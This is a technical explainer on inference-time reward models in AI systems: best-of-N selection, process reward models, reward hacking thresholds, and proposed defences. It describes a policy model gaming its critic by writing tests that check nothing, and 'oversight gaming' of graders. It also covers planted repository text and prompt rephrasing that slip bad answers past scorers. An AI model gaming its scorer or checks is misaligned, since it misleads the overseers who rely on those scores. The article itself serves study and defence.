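# Attacks on reward models that steer AI systems during use

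## How a reward model steers a running system

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that predicts how good, or how safe, the response is. Developers mostly use reward models to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that NVIDIA trained the chat ability of its Nemotron 3.5 Super model this way.

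Some systems also run a reward model after training, while people are using them. These systems use the reward model's scores to choose which of several answers a user receives, or to adjust the wording as the answer is generated. This doesn't change the language model's weights, but the reward model affects every query, so attackers can exploit its errors on any query.

The language model that produces the outputs is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. An exploit is a bad output that the reward model scores highly. People create some exploits to fool the reward model, and others arise without anyone intending them.

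### Learning a score from comparisons

People are poor at giving consistent marks out of ten and rather better at saying which of two answers they prefer. So developers show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt, record the choices, and fit a model that would make those choices likely. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

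P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r is the score. Equal scores predict an even split, a one-point gap predicts that annotators will choose the higher-scored answer 73% of the time, and a three-point gap predicts 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to raise the predicted probability of the annotators' actual choices. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the middle stage of the standard recipe, between fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning.

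Only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt matter, so adding ten points to all of them would change nothing, and a score of 4 means nothing by itself. The annotators also compared only the kinds of answers they were shown, so the score for any answer unlike those is an extrapolation.

In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) use "proxy reward" for the computed score and "true (or gold) reward" for the quality it is meant to measure. They attribute the mismatch between the two to scarce human labels and the difficulty of quantifying aims like helpfulness.

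The OpenHands paper *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) measures how large the mismatch can get in an open-source coding agent. The agent's reward model, which the developers call a critic, learns from outcomes instead of pairwise preferences. The paper reports the critic's AUC, the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, on real users' sessions. Random guessing would score 0.5. A critic trained only on benchmark-style data scored 0.45 to 0.48. Training on whether users merged the code raised the score to 0.58, and training on whether the code survived in the project raised it to 0.69. Even the best of these critics ranks about three pairs in ten in the wrong order. Code survival is also only a proxy for quality, since bad code can survive when nobody looks at it.

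### Three ways to use the score

The simplest procedure is best-of-N, in which the system draws N complete responses from the policy, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues also study a softer version, which picks one of the N at random with probability proportional to exp(λ × score). When λ is near zero, every candidate has about the same chance of being picked, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. Both methods score only complete responses. Increasing N reliably raises the proxy reward, but the true reward can rise for a while and then fall.

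Beam search applies the scorer while solutions are still being written. The policy writes its reasoning one step at a time, and the system keeps, say, four partial solutions. It asks the policy for four possible next steps on each, scores the resulting sixteen partial solutions with a process reward model (a reward model that grades steps of reasoning), and keeps the best four. It repeats this until the solutions are complete. This avoids the computation that best-of-N uses to finish attempts that went wrong early. But the scorer has to judge unfinished work, and one mistaken low score permanently removes a sound line of reasoning. A ten-step solution also goes through ten rounds of selection, compared with one in best-of-N.

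Guided decoding uses the reward model to influence the choice of each token, the word or word fragment that a language model produces at each step. The policy assigns a probability to every possible next token. The system multiplies each probability by exp(w × score), where the score is the reward model's rating of the text so far plus that token, and w sets how strongly the score affects the choice. Then it rescales the results to add up to one and draws a token. Suppose the policy gives "yes" 80% and "no" 20%, and the reward model scores the two continuations 0 and 2. With w at 1, "no" gets a factor of about 7.4 and ends up with 65%. A reward model trained on complete answers has to rate partial ones here, which are very different from its training data. The system also needs access to the policy's token probabilities, while best-of-N only needs to request more answers.

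### The distribution behind them

Behind the softer methods is an explicit trade-off. The operator wants high scores, but also wants outputs that the policy might plausibly have written, because the policy already knows how to produce sensible text. The standard measure of how far the returned outputs have moved from the policy's own is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two distributions match and grows as they part. The distribution that maximises the expected score minus 1/λ times the KL divergence has a closed form:

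q(y | x) = π(y | x) × exp(λ r(x, y)) / Z(x)

Here x is the prompt, y a complete response, π the policy's probability for that response, and r the proxy reward. Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The formula tilts the policy's probabilities exponentially towards high-scoring responses.

Z(x) is impractical to compute because it sums over every response the policy could give. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10 to the power 1,000 possible responses of 200 tokens. Generating token by token has the same problem, because choosing the next token correctly requires averaging exp(λ r) over every way the policy might finish the answer after that token. Guided decoding replaces that average with a single score of the partial response, a substitution that Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge is a heuristic. Their own method combines a helpfulness score and a harm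 score into one number, and the theory behind it covers ranking whole responses but not steering tokens. In their tests, plain best-of-N with the combined score gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that leaves the policy's weights unchanged. Beam search looks for high scores without trying to sample from q.

The approximation may be very close to the ideal distribution. Khalaf and colleagues analyse a variant of best-of-N that draws the number of candidates at random from a Poisson distribution. If scores are uniformly distributed, the variant's KL divergence is at most 0.007 higher than the ideal's at the same expected proxy reward. The approximation is therefore unlikely to be the cause when a live reward model goes wrong. The "ideal" distribution is ideal only with respect to r, so a system that sampled from it perfectly would still favour every exploit that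 r scores too highly.

### Where developers use learned scorers

The best-documented cases are in coding, and OpenHands has published the fullest account. *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model* (Wang, 2025) reports that the OpenHands agent solved 60.6% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, with one attempt per issue and 66.4% with five. OpenHands ran the agent several times on each issue with Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the policy, discarded patches that failed regression and reproduction tests, and submitted the solution with the highest critic score.

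Wang trained that critic on values derived from unit tests. A run that passed every test earned 1, and any other run earned 0. Each earlier action was worth 0.99 times as much as the one after it, so an action fifty steps before a successful finish was worth about 0.6. The critic, a 32-billion-parameter model, learned to predict these values.

The critic that OpenHands released in March 2026 learned from users' sessions instead. Merges and code survival provide labels for only about 4% to 6% of the work, so the critic also learns to predict 24 features that can be annotated in all of it, such as misunderstood intent or scope creep. OpenHands tested it on benchmark tasks where at least one attempt had succeeded and at least one had failed. Taking the highest-scored of eight attempts solved 73.8% of them, against 57.9% for a random pick. This choice of tasks somewhat inflates the critic's advantage,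 since no selector can help when all the attempts succeed or all fail. Accepting the first attempt whose score cleared a threshold took an average of 1.35 attempts rather than eight, and still beat the random pick by 17.7 points.

According to OpenHands' documentation page *Critic (Experimental)*, this critic switches on automatically for customers of the company's own model service. The page warns that the feature is highly experimental.

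Anthropic has published two results of this kind, both from benchmarks. *Claude's extended thinking* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 84.8% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, using computing power equivalent to 256 samples and a learned scoring model to choose among them. Accuracy kept improving past the point where a simple majority vote levelled off. Anthropic said the deployed model did not offer this. Later in 2025, Anthropic used a similar method for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified. It sampled several patches, dropped those that broke the project's visible tests, and used "an internal scoring model" to choose from the rest. The score rose from 77.2% to 82.0%. As with OpenHands' five attempts, the gain came from the tests and the scorer together.

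OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a system that competed in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each subtask, the system generated 10,000 candidate programs, grouped those that behaved alike, and ranked them by test results and a learned scoring function. It could submit 50 programs per problem and scored 213 points, while 50 random submissions would have averaged 156. With 10,000 submissions allowed and no selection, it scored 362, so the selector missed many good programs. OpenAI's next model, o3, scored 396 on the same problems under the 50-submission limit without a learned scorer. The team submitted the 50 samples that had used the most computation. Better policies can evidently do some of a scorer's work, in this case by writing slow but simple programs to check their own answers.

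Learned selection is still in use, though. *SWE-World* (2026) presents a model that simulates a test run on a coding attempt and outputs pass or fail. The system queries the model several times per attempt and submits the attempt with the highest average result.

It is less clear whether the big consumer products use a reward model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes GPT-5.5 Pro as the same underlying model in a setting that uses "parallel test time compute". This means that several lines of work run at once, but the card doesn't explain what turns them into one answer, which could be a vote, a learned scorer, or the model itself reading all the drafts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement lists a Pro version among its subscription plans without explaining the mechanism. Google explains in *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* that its Deep Think mode generates many ideas at once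 and may revise or combine them, but names no scorer. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available in the Gemini app*, likewise describes exploring several hypotheses in parallel. Google DeepMind (2026) is a little more specific about Aletheia, its mathematics research agent, in which a "natural language verifier" looks for flaws in candidate solutions and prompts revisions. That description would fit a purpose-trained scorer and an LLM judge (a general language model prompted to grade) equally well.

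Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) note in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* that the methods behind proprietary models' claimed gold-medal performance were often undisclosed. The Interconnects newsletter post *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* relays statements by OpenAI employees that o3 uses a learned verifier, at least for coding. This second-hand account fits poorly with the simple rule in OpenAI's own contest report, though the product and the contest entry may well have differed.

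### Four sources of pressure

The people and processes that can make a bad output score highly differ considerably in what information they can access and what they can change.

Third parties have the least information and control. Someone who writes a web page or a code file can't see the score, usually can't see the user's question, and can change only their own text, in advance. Suppose a file in a code repository contains the comment "reviewed by the maintainers, all tests pass". If the agent repeats the claim in some of its attempts and the scorer gives it credit, those attempts win. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) calls malicious instructions in third-party content indirect prompt injection, and reports that the model withstood 99.79% of such attacks in an internal test. That figure covers only the model that does the work, so a separate scorer reading the same text would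 need its own test.

Users write the prompt, see the answer and can try again as often as they like, but they usually don't see the score. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can keep rephrasing the prompt until the safety scorer fails to catch the answer, as paid testers tried to do with Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot from 2022.

The policy is better placed than either to game the scorer, because it writes the text being graded and sometimes sees the grade. OpenHands has a retry loop, off by default, that starts when its critic estimates the chance of success at below 60% or the chance of a specific fault at above 75%. The agent then receives its score and the faults, for example "Insufficient Testing (82%)", and tries again, up to three times by default. It can respond by writing real tests, but it can also write tests that check nothing, and the score will still rise if the critic can't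 distinguish them. OpenAI calls the general behaviour "oversight gaming", in which a model reasons about how it will be graded or monitored and acts on that reasoning in a way that defeats the purpose of the check. OpenAI looks for this in model evaluations, not with a live scorer, but the opportunity is similar.

Best-of-N selection uses only the scores and changes only which candidate is returned. Suppose a scorer slightly overrates confident wording. Four draft answers to a medical question may not include one that is both wrong and extremely confident, but a thousand probably will, and best-of-N is likely to pick it. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bid tends to come from whoever overestimated the item the most.

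## Best-of-N sampling: exploits found by selection alone

Best-of-N sampling is subject to the winner's curse on every query, even when nobody is attacking the system. Suppose a reward model's score equals an answer's true quality plus a random error, and the errors average zero over all the answers the policy might write. Among the selected answers, the average error will be positive, because an answer is more likely to score highest if its error is large and positive.

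By itself, the winner's curse only means that the chosen answer is not as good as its score indicates. If quality and error both follow bell curves of the same width, about half of the winner's lead in score over the average answer is error and the rest is real quality. Drawing more candidates would still improve the answers, though by less than their scores rise. Extra candidates do harm only when the highest-scoring answers are worse than those scoring slightly lower.

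Reward models are prone to this fault because they learn from typical answers and must extrapolate to unusual ones. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that a larger N reaches further into the tail of the policy's distribution, where the scores are less reliable. A developer who checks a reward model on a few hundred answers may miss a fault that affects one answer in a thousand, but with N at 1,000, the candidates will include such an answer on 63% of queries.

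*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) gives an example from school mathematics. Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David and twice as much as Raymond, and the problem is to find the difference between David's and Raymond's amounts. Out of 1,000 answers, the reward model gave the highest score to a long, neatly numbered solution that halved the wrong quantity and got 50 pounds instead of 100. With that many attempts, at least one was likely to look careful but be wrong.

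### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show how a good reward model can produce bad results. In it, the policy writes three kinds of answer to a prompt.

| Kind of answer | Probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Good | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| Exploit | 0.01 | 3 | 0 |

The reward model ranks good answers above ordinary ones every time and is badly wrong about only one answer in a hundred. Best-of-N returns an exploit whenever the N candidates include one, and the chance that they include none is 0.99^N. If there are no exploits, it returns a good answer unless all N candidates are ordinary, which happens with probability 0.79^N. The expected true reward is therefore

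V(N) = (0.99^N − 0.79^N) × 1 + 0.79^N × 0.5 = 0.99^N − 0.5 × 0.79^N

A single answer is worth 0.595. The value peaks at about 0.858 at N = 11, then falls to 0.526 at N = 64, which is worse than a single answer, because 64 candidates include at least one exploit 47% of the time. The expected proxy reward rises from 1.22 for a single answer to 2.03 at N = 11 and 2.47 at N = 64, so an operator who watches only the scores will see steady improvement.

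Now suppose a user finds a prompt that, with the same reward model, raises the exploit's probability to 0.10 and lowers the probability of an ordinary answer to 0.70. The expected true reward is now 0.9^N − 0.5 × 0.7^N. It peaks at 0.565 when N = 2, barely above the 0.55 for a single answer. It falls to 0.30 at N = 11, the best setting for ordinary prompts, and to about 0.18 at N = 16.

So an N tuned on ordinary prompts may not be safe against a hostile one. Selection also magnifies the attack, because the hostile prompt lowers the user's true reward by 0.045 without selection and by 0.55 with best-of-11. In a real system the developer can't calculate these curves, and Huang and colleagues note that it may be impossible to know where the decline begins, especially for individual prompts.

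### The hacking threshold

Khalaf and colleagues formally define this rise and fall. They consider selection methods with one adjustable setting, such as N, where raising the setting increases both the expected proxy reward and the KL divergence from the policy. Inference-time reward hacking occurs when the true reward is lower beyond some setting, even though the expected proxy reward and KL divergence are still increasing. They call the setting with the highest true reward the hacking threshold. In the example, the threshold is 11 for ordinary prompts and 2 for the hostile one.

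Their main theorem states that as the setting increases, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has exactly one turning point. To prove it, they replace each proxy reward with its percentile u among the policy's possible answers to the prompt, so that a randomly drawn answer is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. This requires every answer to have a different score, but otherwise loses little, since best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. All N candidates fall below percentile u with probability u^N, so the winner's percentile has density N u^(N−1), and the expected true reward is

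f(N) = ∫ r(u) N u^(N−1) du

where r(u) is the true reward at percentile u and the integral runs from 0 to 1. As N grows, the density piles up near 1, and r at the very top of the scale matters more and more.

The theorem also assumes that the true reward is bounded and that a higher setting shifts probability consistently towards higher percentiles, as best-of-N does. Khalaf and colleagues then derive four possible regimes from how the true reward changes at the two ends of the proxy scale.

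| Regime | True reward at the lowest scores | True reward at the highest scores | Effect of stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monotonic improvement | Rising | Rising | Better throughout |
| Reward hacking | Rising | Falling | Better, then worse |
| Reward grokking | Falling | Rising | Worse, then better |
| Immediate decline | Falling | Falling | Worse throughout |

The table shows that the outcome depends on the reward model, even though the theorem is titled "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". If the reward model's highest scores are accurate, increasing N steadily improves the results, however large N gets.

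The theorem is also too general as stated. Its proof uses a classical result on how often an average can change sign. That result applies to a fixed function, but the function in the proof changes with the setting. Four kinds of answer are enough for a counterexample. Suppose that, from the lowest proxy reward to the highest, their probabilities are 0.5, 0.4, 0.099 and 0.001, and their true rewards are 0.5, 0, 1 and 0. The expected true reward falls from 0.349 at N = 1 to 0.313 at N = 2, rises to 0.331 at N = 3 and about 0.95 at N = 44, then falls to 0.37 at N = 1,000, so the curve has a trough and a peak. For best-of-N, the conclusion holds if the true reward has at most one peak or trough as the proxy reward rises, as in the first example. Otherwise, a developer who tries two or three candidates and sees no gain may give up on a method that would have worked very well with 44.

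### Tuning how hard to select

If too much selection does harm, the obvious remedy is to select less aggressively. Soft best-of-N does this at low values of λ, which make lower-scoring responses more likely to be chosen.

Soft selection doesn't automatically beat best-of-N with a sensible N. With the raw scores of the first example and a very large number of candidates, the best λ is about 1.5, and the expected true reward is only 0.68, against 0.86 for best-of-11. The exponential favours the exploit over the good answer as strongly as it favours the good answer over the ordinary one, and it would favour an exploit with a higher score even more. Khalaf and colleagues avoid this by using percentiles instead of raw scores, so that a wildly inflated score counts no more than any other top-ranked score. With percentiles, soft selection in the example reaches about 0.85.

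Best-of-Poisson is a variant of best-of-N in which the number of candidates is one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution with mean μ. A developer can adjust μ smoothly, while N has to be a whole number. Because the method stays so close to the ideal distribution, a developer can also use it to explore the trade-off between score and KL divergence without retraining the policy. But it still returns the top-scoring candidate, so it still returns exploits. In the example, it peaks at about 0.85, with an average of roughly 12 candidates.

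All three methods need someone to choose the setting, and HedgeTune is an algorithm for doing so. The developer collects a set of answers with both a proxy reward and a true reward, and HedgeTune converts the proxy rewards to percentiles. It then looks for the setting at which a small increase would no longer change the expected true reward. For best-of-N this means solving

∫ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0

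and rounding N to a whole number. The algorithm needs no access to the policy itself, but it does need true-reward labels, at least once. Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or from a stronger reward model that costs too much to run on every query. Both of those are learned scorers as well, so the calibration inherits their mistakes. HedgeTune also relies on the theorem's single turning point. In the four-answer counterexample, a solver could stop at the trough near N = 2 and report it as the best setting.

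In the first of two tests of the approach, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 answers to one prompt and made the proxy reward equal to the true reward except among the top-scoring answers, where they reversed the relationship. When they reversed it for only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection with about 50 or more candidates yielded about 10% more true reward than plain best-of-N.

The second test used real reward models. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the "true" rewards, and the team trained much smaller reward models on between 10,000 and 80,000 of its comparisons, in some runs with 25% label noise to imitate disagreement among annotators. The small models then scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. As in the first test, nobody was trying to fool the scorer, but in some runs the true reward rose and then collapsed. The team found the peak in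 those runs by trying a range of settings, an ordinary hyperparameter search. In other runs the small model's scores conflicted with AlpacaRM's from the start, and the best setting for λ was zero, which means ignoring the small model's scores.

### Limiting what a high score can do

Huang and colleagues explain why best-of-N is so sensitive to N. Let ε be the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error on the policy's own answers to a prompt. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times as likely as the policy does. If it concentrates on the answers with the largest errors, the mean squared error rises from ε² to as much as Nε², and the typical error from ε to as much as √N × ε. On a 0-to-1 scale, a typical error of 0.01 could become 0.1 with 100 candidates and 1 with 10,000, at which point the score may carry no information.

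With too few candidates, the policy may also fail to produce a good answer. The developer has to balance both risks through the choice of N, and Huang and colleagues prove that even the best choice can leave an avoidable loss. In unfavourable cases the loss shrinks only in proportion to ε^(2/3), where ε is the reward model's error, while the best possible method achieves a loss proportional to ε. For an error of 0.01, ignoring other factors, the loss is about 0.046 instead of 0.01.

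Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, controls caution with a second setting, β, so that N controls only the amount of computation.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
2. Find the cutoff c at which the weights max(0, (score − c) / β) average exactly 1.
3. Go through the answers in order and accept each with probability equal to its weight divided by the largest weight possible. Return the first one accepted, or one more fresh answer if all N fail.

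The weights grow linearly with the score, so a very high score gets far less extra weight than it would under an exponential. In the three-answer example with β at 0.22, the cutoff is 1, which gives ordinary answers a weight of 0, good ones 4.5 and exploits 9.1. Since exploits are only 1% of what the policy writes, the method returns one about 9% of the time, for an expected true reward of 0.91. Drawing more candidates brings the results closer to these proportions but doesn't shift the proportions further towards exploits.

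The experimental results were less dramatic. Huang and colleagues used Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, as the policy and compared the two methods with 8,192 candidates. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, best-of-N with the weakest of four reward models was 5.6% less accurate than a single answer, while the pessimistic method was 0.9% more accurate. With the two strongest reward models, best-of-N was very slightly ahead on the same problems. Many of the differences on the other tasks were not statistically significant. The comparison also favoured the pessimistic method, because Huang and colleagues reported results for the best-performing β but kept N fixed at a value far too large for a weak reward model. Choosing β this way requires true-reward labels, although the selection rule itself does not.

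Sriraman and Block (2026) dispute the case against best-of-N in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. (Block also co-wrote the earlier paper they are answering.) They argue that expected true reward is a somewhat artificial target when reward models learn only from comparisons. They instead measure the win rate, which is how often the chosen answer beats a fresh one from the policy. By that measure, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

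The two results are compatible because a win rate counts a disastrous answer the same as a narrow loss. Win rate may be a reasonable way to compare chatbots, but it seems the wrong measure for a safety scorer, since a system that returns something dangerous once in a hundred queries could still have a 99% win rate.

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-N degrades when N is too large, and they propose a simple fix. The system draws N candidates, keeps the top-scoring 1/M of them, and returns one of those at random. In the worked example with M at 5, the top fifth contains about one exploit for every 19 good answers, so the expected true reward approaches 0.95 as N grows and never collapses. A developer still has to choose M. Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the dominant method wherever operators don't need this protection.

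*Best-of-Majority*, a 2026 conference paper, instead proposes discarding answers that appear rarely among the N samples, then ranking the rest by reward. The paper proves that performance doesn't degrade as N grows. The filter removes rare exploits before the ranking, but an exploit would pass if a prompt made the policy repeat it across samples.

### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues consider the pessimistic sampling of Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it holds back every unusual answer equally. Their method, "caution", estimates how unfamiliar each answer is and lowers its score accordingly. It reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning method that rewards an agent for reaching situations it can't yet predict.

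A reward model turns its input into a series of internal representations before it produces a score. Yu and colleagues freeze the reward model and train a second, smaller network to predict one of those representations, using answers that the policy wrote to ordinary prompts. The smaller network therefore predicts well for typical answers and badly for unusual ones. During use, the system subtracts λ times the squared prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. Training the predictor requires no true-reward labels.

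The tests used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy, and the predictor was trained only on problems from the GSM8K training set. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best N | GSM8K, N = 512 | BigBench-Hard, best N | BigBench-Hard, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 | 71.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |
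| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 22.9 | 22.1 |

On GSM8K the penalty removed most of the decline. Yu and colleagues describe the improvement as monotonic in N, but their figures show a drop of 1.5 points from the peak. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks unlike the predictor's training problems, the reward model did more harm than good at N = 512. The best method there was to use the penalty alone, which returns the most familiar-looking answer. The same held on MATH-500, a harder set of maths problems, where the penalty alone reached 13.6% at its best and the penalty combined with the reward model reached 12.3%.

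Full-sized predictors halved the prediction error but reached only 78.4% to 80.2% on GSM8K, compared with 81.3% to 82.2% for the lightweight ones, because they also learned to predict the reward model's representations of strange answers. When Yu and colleagues had the network predict the output of a random network instead of these representations, accuracy at N = 512 never passed 74.9%. The strength of the penalty seems to matter less. Accuracy was 80.2% when the penalty made up 60% of the combined score and 81.0% when it made up 80%.

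The penalty partly detects format. The instructions asked for the final number after a row of hash signs, and the wrong laundry answer left this out. Caution moved that answer from 1st place to 996th. On another problem, it moved a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to 1st. In both cases the more familiar answers were also the correct ones, but an attacker could try writing false answers in exactly the expected format.

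### Combining several scorers

An exploit of one reward model may not fool others that make different mistakes. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino, 2026) combines scorers by weighted addition. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". Each scorer can be a reward model or a language model. A language model's score is the logarithm of the probability it gives the answer. The system draws candidates from the policy and applies soft best-of-N to the weighted total, with a correction because sampling already favours the policy's likely answers.

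The weights all start at 1, and gradient ascent adjusts them to raise the average true reward of the answers selected on a calibration set with true-reward labels. Weights can become negative, so if a reward model reliably scores wrong answers higher, the procedure can learn to count its high scores against an answer. Wang and colleagues note that their method is essentially HedgeTune when it uses a single reward model, a non-negative weight and no adjustment for the policy's own probabilities.

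They tested the calibration with 200 labelled examples. On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice benchmark with images, they paired a vision-language model with artificial reward models of known accuracy, and the calibration gave negative weights to the reward models that did worse than chance. On GSM8K, they combined four small language models as scorers. The calibrated combination improved steadily as the number of candidates rose to 200, and it beat best-of-N with any one of the four as the scorer. The scorers' faults in these tests were artificial or accidental. A negative weight may be risky against an attacker, who could raise an answer's total by writing something that the negatively weighted scorer rates poorly.

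The benefit of adding scorers depends on how independent their errors are. Wang and colleagues analyse a choice between two answers in which m equally good scorers each lean towards the right one by 1 on average, with variance σ² and correlation η between any two scorers. The combination is right with probability

Φ( √( m / (σ² (1 + η(m − 1))) ) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Take σ² = 4. One scorer is right 69% of the time, and sixteen independent scorers together are right 98% of the time. If the correlation is 0.25, sixteen scorers manage only 82%, and no number of them can pass 84%. Reward models trained on similar data with similar methods are likely to share many errors, and a shared error is just what an attacker would want to find.

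In *Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling*, Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos (2025) generated 390 images for each of 200 text prompts and kept the one that a learned scorer rated highest. When the scorer judged only visual appeal, the average appeal score rose from 6.06 to 7.19, but a separate measure of how well the image matched the prompt fell from 0.71 to 0.67. Selecting for prompt match instead raised that measure to 0.80 but lowered the appeal score to 5.83. Riise and colleagues call this effect verifier hacking.

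They also ranked the images by each of three scorers and chose the one with the best average rank, which improved all three scores. Since those scores were also used to choose the image, the result doesn't rule out an exploit that all three scorers share. Gao, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) also combine image scorers by rank in *(1D) Ordered Tokens Enable Efficient Test-Time Search*. They reason that scorers are often complementary, with some better at checking whether an object is present and others at judging colour or style.

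### The same defences against a hostile prompt

Khalaf et al., Huang et al., Yu et al. and Wang et al. all tested their methods on benchmark questions or artificial faults. None tested a method against a person deliberately trying to beat it, and Yu et al. explicitly leave adversarial prompting to future work. The worked example gives some idea of what might happen in that case. In the table below, each method uses a setting that is best or close to best on ordinary prompts, and the last three have a very large number of candidates.

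| Method | Setting | True reward, ordinary prompt | True reward, hostile prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single answer | none | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Best-of-N | N = 11 | 0.86 | 0.30 |
| Best-of-Poisson | μ = 10.6 | 0.85 | 0.30 |
| Soft best-of-N on percentiles | λ = 11.8 | 0.85 | 0.29 |
| Pessimistic sampling | β = 0.22 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Random pick from the top fifth | M = 5 | 0.95 | 0.50 |

Every method comfortably beats a single answer on the ordinary prompt but does worse than one on the hostile prompt. The methods all limit how much selection can multiply an exploit's probability, so the final risk still depends on how likely the exploit was before selection. Picking at random from the top fifth of answers multiplies that probability by at most five, which can raise 1% to a tolerable 5% but can also raise 10% to 50%.

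A developer who expected hostile prompts could choose a more careful setting, such as picking from the top 30% of answers instead of the top 20%. The expected true reward would then be 0.82 on the ordinary prompt and 0.67 on the hostile one. This trade-off looks good only for an attack of this strength. If the user found a prompt that made 30% of the policy's answers exploits, the top 30% would consist entirely of exploits, and the expected true reward would be zero.

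## Process reward models that guide reasoning step by step

In beam search with a process reward model (PRM), the winner's curse applies at every reasoning step, not just once per query. If the search selects a bad step early, later steps build on it.

Some PRMs estimate whether each step is correct, because their developers trained them on solutions with the first mistake marked. Others estimate the chance that a partial solution will end in the right answer. To create training labels for these, developers have a language model finish each partial solution several times and record the share of correct endings. The search system turns the step scores into one score for the whole path, for example by taking the latest, the lowest, the average or the product. An exploit that works under one of these rules can fail under another.

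### How many candidates a noisy scorer can handle

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, calculate how many candidates a scorer can compare before its errors outweigh the real differences in quality. Suppose the search compares n possible next steps. One is right, and it is better than the wrong ones by D on the scorer's scale. Each score equals the step's quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation s.

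The right step gets a single random error. The wrong steps get n − 1 of them, and the highest-scoring wrong step usually has one of the largest. When n is large, the largest of n − 1 errors averages about

s × √(2 ln(n − 1))

On average, the right step outscores the best wrong one only if D is greater than this. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives the limit:

n = 1 + exp(D² / 2s²)

Their beam search with width k keeps k partial solutions and tries k next steps for each, which makes k² candidates. The largest useful width is therefore the square root of the candidate limit, rounded down.

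| D/s | Limit on candidates | Widest useful beam | Limit without the approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 8.4 | 2 | about 28 |
| 3 | 91 | 9 | about 450 |

The limit rises very steeply as the scorer becomes less noisy, so a developer gains more from reducing noise than from widening the beam. The last column uses the exact average of the largest error. The square-root formula overstates that average when there are few candidates, which makes the simple limit too low.

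The assumptions Dalal and colleagues make don't support their claim that search should start to do harm beyond the limit. Beyond it, the highest-scoring wrong step tends to outscore the right one. But if every score is equally noisy, the right step is still more likely to come top than any particular wrong step, so taking the top score beats picking at random. With D/s at 1 and 16 candidates, six times the limit, the top-scoring step is right about 26% of the time, against 6% for a random pick. For search to do worse than no search, the scorer has to systematically score some wrong steps too high.

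### Wider beams on real questions

Dalal and colleagues ran beam search on MR-BEN, which has 5,975 questions in ten subjects including maths, medicine and logic. They used three small language models as policies and tested two scorers. One was perplexity, which measures how well the policy predicts its own text. It needs no training, but it isn't a reward model and isn't directly connected to correctness. The other was Math-Shepherd, a PRM trained on maths. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with no selection (width 1) and with 16 candidates per step (width 4).

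| Policy | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | PRM, width 1 | PRM, width 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

With perplexity as the scorer, Llama lost 5.4 points at width 4 and Mistral lost 3.9. With the PRM, the three models gained between 3.4 and 8.9 points. The standard errors reach 3.7 points, so the individual differences are uncertain, but the contrast between the two scorers holds for all three models.

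The results fit the formula but do not really test it, because the team inferred each scorer's limit from the outcomes instead of measuring D and s. The team also did not find the width at which the PRM stops helping. At width 4, one subject with one random seed already took about a week on one graphics processor.

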